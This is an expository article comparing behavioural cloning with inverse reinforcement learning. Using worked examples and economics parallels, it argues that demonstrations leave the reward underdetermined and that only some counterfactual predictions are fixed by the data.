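# Does inferring a reward generalise better than copying behaviour when the reward cannot be pinned down?

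## Copying behaviour, inferring rewards, and the claim that rewards generalise better

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task from records of someone performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver weighs following distance against speed, lane changes and the distance to pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could confidently specify how much weight each factor should get.

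The two dominant approaches in the field are behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator, which is the person or program whose behaviour was recorded (papers often say "expert"). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue, then plans with that reward. It takes more work, and the best-known justification for it is that a reward still guides action where the copied behaviour no longer fits. However, many rewards explain the same records, and they can lead to different actions once circumstances change.

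### States, actions, rewards and values

Both approaches usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices in sequence. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and dynamics P(s'|s,a), which give the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The process also has a reward R, which scores each state or each action in a state, and a discount factor γ, a weight below 1 applied to a reward for each step it is delayed.

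For example, a commuter might leave home each morning by either a bridge or a ring road. The ring road is predictable, but the bridge is jammed with probability 0.2 and otherwise clear. Either way, she reaches the office at the next step and stays there. Her reward is roughly minus the number of minutes she loses: −10 on a clear bridge, −40 on a jammed one, −25 on the ring road, and 0 at home and at the office. This reward is state-only, meaning that it doesn't depend on the action she takes in each state.

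A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a state is the expected sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, and the value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the expected sum from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. With γ = 0.9, taking the bridge from home has a value of 0.9 × (0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × −40) = −14.4 for the commuter, and taking the ring road has a value of 0.9 × −25 = −22.5, so the bridge is the better choice.

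### Behavioural cloning

Cloning is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator took in it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure in four steps: collect the pairs, choose a form for the policy (such as a linear model or a neural network), choose a loss that measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones, and adjust the policy's parameters until the loss is small. The result is the cloned policy. If the commuter took the bridge on 167 of 200 recorded mornings, the cloned policy takes the bridge from home with probability 0.835.

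This calculation doesn't use the odds of a jam or a theory of why she prefers the bridge, because cloning doesn't require knowing the dynamics or assuming that she is pursuing something. It does need a rule for states that are not in the data. The crudest is a baseline that Abbeel and Ng called "mimic the expert", which repeats the demonstrator's action in any state where it has a record of one and picks at random everywhere else. A neural network uses a less crude rule, carrying actions over from states that look similar.

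### Inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for Markov decision processes in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: given optimal behaviour, find the reward. Their central result is a test for whether a state-only reward makes a given policy optimal, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer that Jordan Alexander wrote in 2018, sets it out. Label the demonstrator's action in every state a₁, write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ for the table under some other action a, I for the identity matrix, and R for the list of rewards. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

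(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

In this expression, (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for someone who always does what the demonstrator does. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ compares where the demonstrator's action leads with where the alternative leads. For a commuter who always takes the bridge, the test reduces to one inequality with three unknown rewards, 0.8 × R(clear) + 0.2 × R(jam) ≥ R(ring road).

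Every term in the test depends on the dynamics, so the test can't be run without them. Definitions of the problem therefore include them among the inputs. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian treatment (2007) defines the problem as learning the reward "given the dynamics of the system" and the demonstrator's behaviour, and the classical set-up in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) includes fully known transition probabilities. When these probabilities can't be written down, the learner needs a substitute, usually trial runs in the environment or a simulator. This creates an asymmetry between the two approaches, because part of the information a planner uses in a new situation comes from the dynamics rather than the demonstrations.

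Reward inference also needs a behaviour model, an assumption about how reward turns into behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed exact optimality, meaning the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest long-run value. The recorded commuter breaks that assumption because she took the ring road on 33 mornings and the other route on the rest. An exactly optimal commuter would use both routes only if their values to her were exactly equal.

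The usual remedy is to assume soft optimality, meaning that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where λ is a noise level. Better actions are then likelier, but poor ones remain possible. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that such a demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, which lets the model treat a poor action as a random mistake. (Strictly, Q then includes future bonuses, but the commuter has no further choices after leaving home, so the two versions coincide for her.) Soft optimality approaches exact optimality as λ falls to zero. *Robust Successor Features* (2026), a paper on transfer in reinforcement learning, notes that a policy of this form becomes exactly greedy in that limit and uniformly random as λ grows without limit.

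The choice of model affects how much can be inferred from the records. Under exact optimality, a commuter's always taking the bridge shows only that the bridge is at least as good as the ring road. Under soft optimality, the frequencies also show the size of the gap in value. A split of 167 to 33 implies a gap of λ × ln(167/33), or about 1.62λ. With λ = 5, this is 8.1, the difference between −14.4 and −22.5.

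Given data, dynamics and a behaviour model, most algorithms start with a guess at the reward. They then repeatedly work out how someone pursuing that reward would behave, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, and correct the guess. In the maximum causal entropy method that Gleave and Toyer describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from the kerb. Each round computes the soft-optimal policy for the current weights, then raises the weight on features that the demonstrator accumulates more of than the policy does and lowers it on the rest. The output is a reward and a policy optimised for it.

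Abbeel and Ng's algorithm shows that such a loop can succeed while learning little about the true reward. It looks for a policy whose accumulated features match the demonstrator's to within ε. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights whose absolute values total at most 1, that policy scores within ε of the demonstrator on the true reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the reward correctly. The guarantee holds in the environment where the algorithm matched the features, but it doesn't cover planning with the intermediate reward in a different environment.

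### The claim and the objection to it

Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Four years later, Abbeel and Ng repeated the claim and said that the entire field of reinforcement learning rests on this presupposition. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still list it as a presupposition but omit "robust", and *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* keeps only the point about succinctness.

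Arora and Doshi, crediting Russell, argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, probably makes a learned policy unusable because there is no straightforward way to revise it. They say the reward is unaffected, so one can simply plan again. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish learning how a demonstrator solves a task from learning why, and expect the "why" to generalise better when the dynamics or the task change. Their survey also credits ordinary imitation with some generalisation to unseen cases that share structure with the recorded ones, so both approaches generalise, but in different ways.

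Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction and may fail at junctions the expert never reached. A robot that infers a reward may learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can look for such roads anywhere. The example is persuasive, but it depends largely on the choice of features. Somebody has already decided that speed limits and stop signs are what matter, and that they matter equally in every part of the city.

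All of these statements are about the demonstrator's actual reward, which the demonstrations do not single out. In their abstract, Ng and Russell list "degeneracy", the existence of many rewards for which the observed policy is optimal, as a key issue. A reward of zero everywhere passes their test for any policy. Soon after the city example, Gammelli and colleagues call the reward unidentifiable from demonstrations alone. Some of the leftover differences are harmless, since doubling every reward never changes the best policy. Many others do change it, as Gleave and Toyer point out, though perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited. The commuter example shows that the best policy can change in visited states too. Suppose that fast traffic on a high bridge frightens her and she finds jams restful, so that a clear bridge is worth −18 to her and a jammed one −8. The average over her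 mornings is the same as before, so the bridge is still worth −14.4 and her behaviour is unchanged under both exact and soft optimality. Then roadworks raise the chance of a jam from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Commuter's reward | Clear bridge | Jammed bridge | Ring road | Share of bridge trips before roadworks | Share during roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes jams | −10 | −40 | −25 | 83% | 37% |
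| Dislikes fast traffic | −18 | −8 | −25 | 83% | 91% |

The shares assume soft optimality with λ = 5. Both rewards are feasible, meaning that they produce the demonstrated behaviour under the assumed dynamics and behaviour model. The cloned policy still predicts 83%. If the commuter dislikes jams, that prediction is badly wrong, and planning with the correct reward would have predicted the change. If she dislikes fast traffic, the clone is off by eight percentage points, while planning as if she disliked jams is off by 54.

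Arora and Doshi recommend comparing methods by the loss in value, which is how much worse the learned policy does than the demonstrator's when both are scored with the true reward. The distance between the inferred reward and the true one is a poor measure in cases like this, because rewards that differ greatly in size can lead to the same behaviour. Calculating the loss in value requires knowing the true reward, so it only works on test problems where the experimenter wrote the reward.

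### What counts as a new situation

"New" covers several changes that put different demands on a reward, and general statements of the claim tend to run them together.

The mildest change is the loss of an option or the addition of a known cost. For example, the council closes the bridge, or charges a toll that the planner can express in the same units as the reward, and the roads are otherwise unchanged. A planner can delete the option or subtract the toll and recalculate, while a cloned policy has no reward to subtract the toll from. Economists face the same choice when they forecast the effect of a new tax, because they can use structural models that estimate preferences or reduced-form models that fit behaviour directly.

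Roadworks change the dynamics from P to some new P'. The states and actions are the same as in the records, but the actions now lead to different places, or to the same places with different probabilities. Transfer here means using a reward inferred in one environment to plan in another, and changed dynamics are the standard test of it. The learner may also differ from the expert. Gammelli and colleagues note that a policy that is optimal for the expert may be wrong for a robot with a different body or capabilities, even if the two work in the same room.

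A learned reward may also have to cover states that the demonstrator never visited, such as a riverside street that the commuter has never driven down. Arora and Doshi expect that the reward "simply needs to be extended" to new states, whereas a policy would have to be discarded. But the records contain no choice that bears directly on what the street is worth to her, so extending the reward requires an assumption, for instance that the street's worth depends on features it shares with streets she has used.

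A learner can end up in such a state even if the world doesn't change. A cloned policy makes small errors that carry it away from the demonstrator's usual path, where it has less training data and so makes more errors. This mismatch between the states in the training data and those the learner meets in use is called covariate shift. Gammelli and colleagues describe one remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the demonstrator says what she would have done in the states it reached, and the learner is retrained on her answers. DAgger corrects the clone without inferring a reward, but it requires a demonstrator who is still available.

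## What demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward

Even if the learner has enough recordings to know the demonstrator's policy exactly in every state, and also knows the dynamics and the discount factor, many rewards still fit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find this unsurprising, since there can be several reasons for doing the same thing. The number of rewards that fit depends on the behaviour model, and far more fit under exact optimality than under soft optimality.

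From here on, r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. If the reward also depends on the next state, r(s,a) is its average over the possible next states. E_P[V(s')] is the average of a function V over the states s' that action a can lead to under the dynamics P.

### Exact optimality

*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the feasible rewards through the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). This is what the demonstrator would gain by taking action a once in state s and then returning to the usual policy. A reward is feasible if no action in any state has a positive advantage, because a positive one would mean that the demonstrator could do better by deviating there. Written out, a reward is feasible when some function V satisfies

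r(s,a) + γE_P[V(s')] ≤ V(s) for every state and action,

with equality for the actions that the demonstrator takes. This is Ng and Russell's test again, extended to rewards that depend on the action.

A constant reward c is consistent with any demonstrations because it makes every action optimal. With discount factor γ, every state has value V = c/(1−γ). For any action, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is c + γc/(1−γ), which also equals c/(1−γ). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call such rewards trivial solutions in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

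One could exclude constant rewards by assuming that the demonstrator uses every optimal action and no others, so that any action missing from the records must be strictly worse. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) use this stricter condition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It doesn't help much, because adding a millionth of a point to a constant reward whenever the demonstrator's action is taken is enough to satisfy it.

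Solving the inequality for the reward shows how much freedom there is:

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE_P[V(s')] − d(s,a),

where d(s,a) is zero for demonstrated actions and can be any number from zero upwards for the rest. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same expression for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With n states, k actions and one demonstrated action per state, there are n free values of V and n(k−1) free values of d. That makes nk, which is how many numbers the reward contains in the first place. The demonstrations restrict the sign of each d, but they don't fix a single number.

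### Soft optimality

Soft optimality does better because it also uses the frequencies of the actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from three equations that describe a soft-optimal demonstrator:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_P[V(s')]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The first is the usual definition of the value of an action. The second gives the value of a state, including the bonus for randomising, and the third is the soft-optimal choice rule. Taking logarithms in the third equation gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the first equation for Q and rearranging gives

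**r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE_P[V(s')].**

So every feasible reward has this form for some V. The problem is hard because the converse also holds, so every V gives a feasible reward. If we choose any numbers for V and compute r from the formula, then r(s,a) + γE_P[V(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s). Substituting this into the second equation gives V(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the last term is zero and the chosen V solves the equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this solution is unique, since recomputing the values from any two candidate solutions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its size. The chosen V is therefore the true value function for that reward, and the demonstrated π is its soft-optimal policy.

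Cao and colleagues confirm the result by counting. A reward on n states and k actions consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only k−1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n numbers free, the values V(s), one for each state. With 100 states and five actions, the policy supplies 400 of the 500 numbers and leaves the other 100 free. One of these doesn't matter, since raising V by the same amount everywhere only adds a constant to the reward. The count assumes that the learner knows λ; otherwise the whole reward is known only in units of λ.

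The result doesn't depend much on the details of the model. Skalse and colleagues find the same ambiguity for a demonstrator who gets no bonus for randomising but follows the same exponential rule in taking better actions more often. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to more general spaces, where the reward is also undetermined on any set of states and actions that the demonstrator has zero probability of reaching.

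Economists use the same equations under the name of dynamic discrete choice. In their version, people always take the best available option rather than randomising, but the payoff of each option includes a random shock that they can see and the researcher can't. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are the same exponentials as above. Kang proves that with matching scales the two models give identical distributions of states and actions for the same reward, so they can't be told apart from recorded behaviour. He attributes the classical result on what can be recovered from such data to a 2002 paper by the economists Magnac and Thesmar.

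### Two rewards at a junction

In a small example, a demonstrator starts at a junction s, where action L leads to a place x and action R leads to a place y. At x the demonstrator chooses between actions m and n, at y between two other actions, and then the episode ends. Here λ = 1, γ = 0.9, and V is 0 once the episode is over. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that, for this kind of task, once the final value is fixed at 0, each choice of V for the earlier states and times gives exactly one feasible reward. The free numbers in this example are V(s), V(x) and V(y).

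The table gives the demonstrator's policy and two feasible rewards. The first sets all three values to 0, and the second differs only in setting V(x) to 1.54.

| Place and action | Probability | Reward with V = 0 everywhere | Reward with V(x) = 1.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, action L | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| s, action R | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| x, action m | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.43 |
| x, action n | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
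| y, either action | 0.5 each | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Under the first reward, the demonstrator likes turning left, and x and y have the same value. Under the second reward, the demonstrator likes both turns equally but goes left because x is better than y. From the junction, x is worth 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, which is log(0.8/0.2), the gap in value needed to produce a split of 80 to 20.

The demonstrations fix only the sum of the two motives:

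r(s,L) − r(s,R) + 0.9 × (V(x) − V(y)) = 1.39.

The 1.39 can be divided in any way between the immediate reward for turning left and the value of reaching x, and one part can be negative. If V(x) is 3.08, for example, the reward for turning left is −1.39, and the demonstrator turns left anyway because the value of x outweighs it. Cao and colleagues see this as the fundamental difficulty. The value of an action combines its immediate reward with preferences about the future state, and behaviour in one environment reveals only the combination.

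The demonstrations do determine some differences in reward. At x, action m's reward is log 9, or 2.20, higher than n's under both rewards and every other feasible one. Both actions end the episode, so the difference can't come from later rewards. In general, when two actions in the same state have the same chances of leading to each next state, the demonstrations determine the difference in their rewards. Otherwise, they determine it only relative to the unknown values of the next states.

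### Why the extra terms are invisible

Adding V(s) − γE_P[V(s')] to a reward is called potential shaping, and it dates from a paper by Ng and colleagues in 1999. Any two feasible rewards under soft optimality differ by potential shaping. To see why it leaves behaviour alone, add up the extra terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, using the state that actually comes next in place of the average:

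[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + … = V(s₀).

Every value after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel, and the remaining term depends only on where the path starts. All policies therefore gain the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

In the junction example, the second reward gives 1.39 less than the first for turning left and 1.54 more for either action at x. Discounted back to the junction, the 1.54 becomes 1.39, which exactly offsets the reduction for turning left.

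The cancellation relies on the deduction matching the state the action leads to. If a reward can depend on the actual next state s', the shaping term can be V(s) − γV(s'), which is how Skalse and colleagues define it, apart from the sign. This form is harmless in every environment because the deduction changes with the destination. A reward r(s,a) can't depend on the next state, so it contains γE_P[V(s')] instead, an average taken under the old dynamics P. The second junction reward therefore deducts 1.39 for turning left even if the left turn no longer leads to x.

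Allowing the reward to depend on the next state doesn't solve the problem, though. Skalse and colleagues show that it introduces a second freedom, which they call S'-redistribution. The learner can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another, as long as the average under P stays the same. The two commuters in the earlier example differed in this way.

### The reward that reproduces cloning

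Setting V to 0 in every state gives the simplest feasible reward,

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s).

This reward is 0 for an action the demonstrator always takes and increasingly negative for rarer actions. Computing it requires the policy and the noise level but not the dynamics, which is unusual in inverse reinforcement learning.

Planning with this reward produces the cloned policy in every environment that has the same states and actions. Under any dynamics P', if V is 0 everywhere, then Q(s,a) equals the reward, λ log π(a|s), and the value of each state is λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = 0. So V = 0 solves the equations for P', and it is the only solution. The soft-optimal policy is therefore exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s).

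This is because the expected reward in each state exactly offsets the bonus for randomising. No state is better than any other, so the planner's choices don't depend on where its actions lead. Cao and colleagues call a demonstrator with a constant value function myopic. Copying is the right way to generalise from such a demonstrator.

Unrestricted reward inference therefore includes cloning as one of its answers. The log π reward fits the demonstrations as well as the demonstrator's true reward does, and further demonstrations in the same environment will never provide evidence against it. This reward is often too artificial to be one that a real person has. A driver, for instance, presumably cares where a road goes. But the learner has to bring that belief about drivers to the problem, for example by ruling out rewards that depend on the action.

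The log π reward is also central among the feasible rewards rather than extreme. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) averages all the feasible rewards whose value functions stay within a fixed bound and obtains log π, up to scale. The bound is symmetric about zero, so the shaping terms cancel and only the policy term is left. The central position of log π comes from the choice of bound and doesn't make it more likely to be the true reward.

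The planner matches cloning exactly only if it is soft-optimal with the same λ as the demonstrator. A planner that maximises the total of λ log π without the bonus may instead choose an unusual action to reach states where the demonstrator nearly always takes the same action, because log π is close to 0 there and negative elsewhere.

Lazzati and Metelli also derive a version of this reward for exact optimality, again as an average. It is 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for any other. If the demonstrator has visited every state, a planner that copies the demonstrator gets 1 at every step, and no policy can get more, whatever the dynamics are.

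### Planning under new dynamics

The same algebra shows what any other feasible reward would do in a new environment. Take a reward with some V, inferred under P, and use it to plan under P'. Adding and subtracting γE_P'[V(s')] splits it into two parts:

r(s,a) = { λ log π(a|s) + γ(E_P' − E_P)[V(s')] } + { V(s) − γE_P'[V(s')] }.

Here (E_P' − E_P)[V(s')] is the average of V over the next states under the new dynamics, minus its average under the old ones. The second pair of braces contains potential shaping for the new dynamics, which has no effect on behaviour there. This is a short consequence of Cao and colleagues' formula and the cancellation above: planning with r under P' gives the same policy as planning under P' with

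**λ log π(a|s) + γ(E_P' − E_P)[V(s')].**

The first term on its own gives the cloned policy. The second is a correction for each action, positive if the action leads to states with higher V under the new dynamics than before, and negative if it leads to states with lower V. The correction is zero for any action whose consequences haven't changed. Planning carries the effect back to earlier decisions, so a change at one junction can alter the route chosen several steps earlier.

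The commuter's roadworks provide a check. They raise the probability of a jam from 0.2 to 0.6, so the correction for the bridge is

0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) × (V(jam) − V(clear)).

If she dislikes jams, V(jam) is −40 and V(clear) is −10. The correction is −10.8, which turns the bridge's earlier advantage of 8.1 over the ring road into a disadvantage of 2.7. With λ = 5, she then takes the bridge on 37% of mornings. If she dislikes fast traffic, V(jam) is −8 and V(clear) is −18, so the correction is +3.6 and she takes the bridge on 91% of mornings. Planning with the full rewards gave the same figures earlier.

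When the dynamics change, any difference between the cloned policy and the policy planned from a feasible reward comes from the correction, which depends on V. The demonstrations do not constrain V. The correction is right if it uses the demonstrator's true V, but a wrong V can shift the policy in the wrong direction and leave the learner worse off than if it had copied. The claimed advantage of inferring rewards therefore depends on getting V from something other than the demonstrations, such as an assumption about the form of the reward or a second environment.

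V matters in a new situation only if the situation changes where actions lead. For example, swapping the two roads at the junction makes L lead to y, so the two rewards in the table no longer agree. Removing an action without changing where the others lead does not make V matter, because E_P' and E_P are then the same for every remaining action.

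## New situations in which every feasible reward predicts the same behaviour

Even when demonstrations are consistent with more than one reward, they can determine how the demonstrator would act in some new situations. The simplest case is when an action is removed and the remaining actions have the same effects as before. Every feasible reward then predicts the same behaviour, which can differ greatly from the cloned policy.

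### Removing an action at the junction

In the junction example, the demonstrator turns left towards x 80% of the time, and at x takes action m 90% of the time. Suppose m becomes unavailable and the demonstrator knows this before reaching the junction. The cloned policy can adjust at x by taking n every time, but it still turns left at the junction 80% of the time because nothing about the junction has changed.

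A planner works backwards from x. Under the first feasible reward, which has V = 0 everywhere, action n is worth −2.30, so x is now worth −2.30 instead of 0. Turning left is then worth −0.22 + 0.9 × (−2.30), or about −2.3, while turning right is still worth −1.61. Turning right is therefore better by about 0.69, which reduces the probability of turning left to 0.33. Under the second reward, n is worth −0.76 and turning left is worth −1.61 + 0.9 × (−0.76), also about −2.3, so the predicted probability is again 0.33.

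The same happens for any V. The reward for turning left contains −0.9V(x), and the reward for n contains V(x), so the value of turning left after the removal is

log 0.8 + V(s) − 0.9V(x) + 0.9 × (log 0.1 + V(x)) = log 0.8 + V(s) + 0.9 log 0.1.

V(x) has cancelled, and V(s) is part of the value of both turning left and turning right, so it doesn't affect the choice. The odds of turning left rather than right are therefore 0.8 × 0.1^0.9 to 0.2, or about 1 to 2, under every feasible reward.

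The factor 0.1^0.9 measures how much the demonstrator loses when m disappears. The demonstrator takes m nine times in ten, so the loss is large and x becomes a worse place to go. If n disappeared instead, the factor would be 0.9^0.9, and the probability of turning left would fall only to 0.78.

This calculation depends on soft optimality, which lets us infer differences in value from how often the demonstrator makes each choice. Suppose instead that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, always turns left and always takes m. Then n might be almost as good as m, so that the demonstrator would still turn left without m, or so bad that it would turn right. Both possibilities fit the demonstrations, so the demonstrations no longer determine what it would do without m.

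Even under soft optimality, the prediction can be sensitive to rare actions. If the demonstrator takes n 5% of the time rather than 10%, the predicted probability of turning left is 0.21 instead of 0.33. The prediction also depends on the discount factor γ, which the learner has to know. With γ = 0.5, the predicted probability would be 0.56.

### Structural and reduced-form models

Economists have long argued about whether predictions like this justify inferring preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two sides with the two approaches in machine learning. A structural model infers the preferences and beliefs behind people's choices, as inverse reinforcement learning does. A reduced-form model, the counterpart of imitation learning, summarises the choices without inferring preferences, so it doesn't have to assume that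 people are rational. Rawat and Rust trace the case for structural models to work at the Cowles Foundation in the 1940s, and cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that they are better at predicting the effects of a change in government policy.

Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. The tax has varied little, so there is little past data on what people would do if it were much lower. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated a structural model of how Danes own and trade cars, then used it to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

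Rawat and Rust don't claim that reduced-form models are useless for prediction. If a tax has changed often enough, a researcher can include it as an input to the model and estimate its effect directly. Similarly, if the recordings include days when m was unavailable and the demonstrator knew it, a clone that takes the list of available actions as an input can learn to turn left a third of the time without a theory of why the demonstrator does so. The structural approach has its clearest advantage when the records contain nothing like the proposed change.

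### Which changes leave the prediction determined

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive a general test for whether the data determine a prediction. They start from the fact, also noted by Cao and colleagues, that the data leave one free number in the reward for each state.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues take the free numbers to be the rewards of one reference action, J, in every state. Write r_J for that list of rewards, r_a for the rewards of another action a, and P_J and P_a for the tables of transition probabilities under the two actions. The formula with V can be solved for V using action J, and substituting the result into the formula for action a gives

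r_a = M_a r_J + b_a, where M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹.

The term b_a depends only on the dynamics and the demonstrated choice probabilities. Once r_J is fixed, all the other rewards follow.

Now suppose that something changes. Each reward list r_a becomes H_a r_a + g_a, where H_a is a table of known multipliers and g_a is a list of known amounts. The dynamics may change as well, which turns M_a into M'_a. The demonstrator's new behaviour has to satisfy the same kind of equation as the old. Writing that equation down and substituting for r_a gives

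(H_a M_a − M'_a H_J) r_J + known terms = b'_a.

The new choice probabilities appear only in b'_a, and the unknown rewards appear only in r_J. The prediction is therefore determined if and only if the bracket is zero for every action. A researcher can check this from the dynamics and a description of the change, without estimating any rewards.

If the change only adds known amounts, every H_a is the identity matrix and M'_a equals M_a, so the bracket is zero. If an action is removed, the bracket is also zero for the remaining actions. If the dynamics alone change, the bracket is zero only when M'_a equals M_a for every action, which is rare.

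| Change | Example | Is the new behaviour determined? |
|---|---|---|
| Add known amounts to rewards | Bonuses for teachers who attend more classes | Yes |
| Remove an action | No visits to a doctor in the first days of an illness | Yes, if the other actions lead where they did before |
| Multiply every reward by the same number | Double all costs and benefits | Yes |
| Change some rewards by a percentage | A 10% subsidy on the cost of entering a market | Not in realistic dynamic models |
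| Give one group another group's rewards | Entry costs from one market applied in another | Only in special cases, such as replacing all rewards when both groups face the same dynamics |
| Add an action | Insurance for farmers | Only if its rewards and effects combine those of existing actions in a particular way |
| Change the dynamics or the discount factor | A different rule for how a state evolves | Generally not, without restrictions on the reward |

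A toll is an example of the first row. Suppose the city charges the commuter a bridge toll when she leaves home, and she dislikes paying it as much as losing five minutes. The bridge's advantage over the ring road falls from 8.1 to 3.1, so with λ = 5 she takes the bridge on 65% of mornings instead of 83%. The prediction is the same whether she dislikes jams or fast traffic. For the roadworks, the predictions from these two rewards differed by 54 percentage points.

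However, the learner needs the toll in the units of the reward. If the toll is in euros, the learner also needs the number of minutes of driving the commuter would accept to save a euro. It usually has to estimate that exchange rate from variation in the data.

Percentage changes fail because nobody can work out 10% of an unknown cost. This problem arises in John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus operator replaces engines, a founding work of the field. Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run. He then predicted how often the operator would replace engines at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if replacement costs can vary with mileage, demonstrations alone don't determine how raising those costs by a given percentage would change the operator's behaviour.

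### A firm that enters and leaves a market

To see how large the disagreements can be, Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm whose true costs they know. Each period, the firm chooses whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active costs 5.5 per period, and leaving earns a scrap value of 10 from selling equipment. Demand moves at random between high, medium and low. They suppose that a researcher knows how profits depend on demand and how often the firm enters and leaves, but not the two costs or the scrap value.

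Researchers usually get round this by assuming that either the scrap value or the fixed cost of staying active is zero. Both assumptions are false here, but each resulting model still reproduces the firm's original behaviour exactly.

| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost per period | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
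| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Same, with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Same, with 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Same, with all demand levels equally likely next period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The wrong costs are the true ones plus potential shaping. Setting the fixed cost to zero raises the value of already being in the market by 110. With γ = 0.95, this adds 110 to the scrap value and deducts 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 from the reward for entering. An active firm gains 110 and loses 104.5 each period, and the difference of 5.5 cancels its fixed cost. Setting the scrap value to zero is the same shaping with −10 in place of 110.

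All three models predict the same response to a subsidy of 0.9. Their predictions for a 10% discount differ because it amounts to a subsidy of 0.9 in the true model, a tax of 0.05 in the second and a subsidy of 11.35 in the third. The second model therefore predicts a change in the wrong direction. In the third, the discount is so large that the firm repeatedly enters the market to collect it and then leaves. The chance that the firm stays when demand is medium falls from 81% to 0.4% in the third model, compared with 70% in the true model.

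In the last row the dynamics change, but all three models still make the same prediction because they are built on the correct assumption that the unknown costs don't depend on demand. Feasible rewards of this form can differ only in the value of already being in the market. Under the new demand pattern, entering still puts the firm in the market and leaving still takes it out, so this difference doesn't affect the prediction.

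Correct restrictions on the form of the reward can therefore determine more predictions, even if they don't identify the whole reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions about changed dynamics use restrictions of this kind. Those predictions are determined if the restrictions are correct, but a good fit to past behaviour doesn't show that the restrictions are correct.

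### Crops and a fertiliser tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also apply their results to real data on American farmland, covering 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, with data for 132 of them starting in 2008. Each year, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops, and owners rarely switch. About 85% of fields in crops stay in crops the next year, while only 1.6% of fields that have gone two years without crops return to crops.

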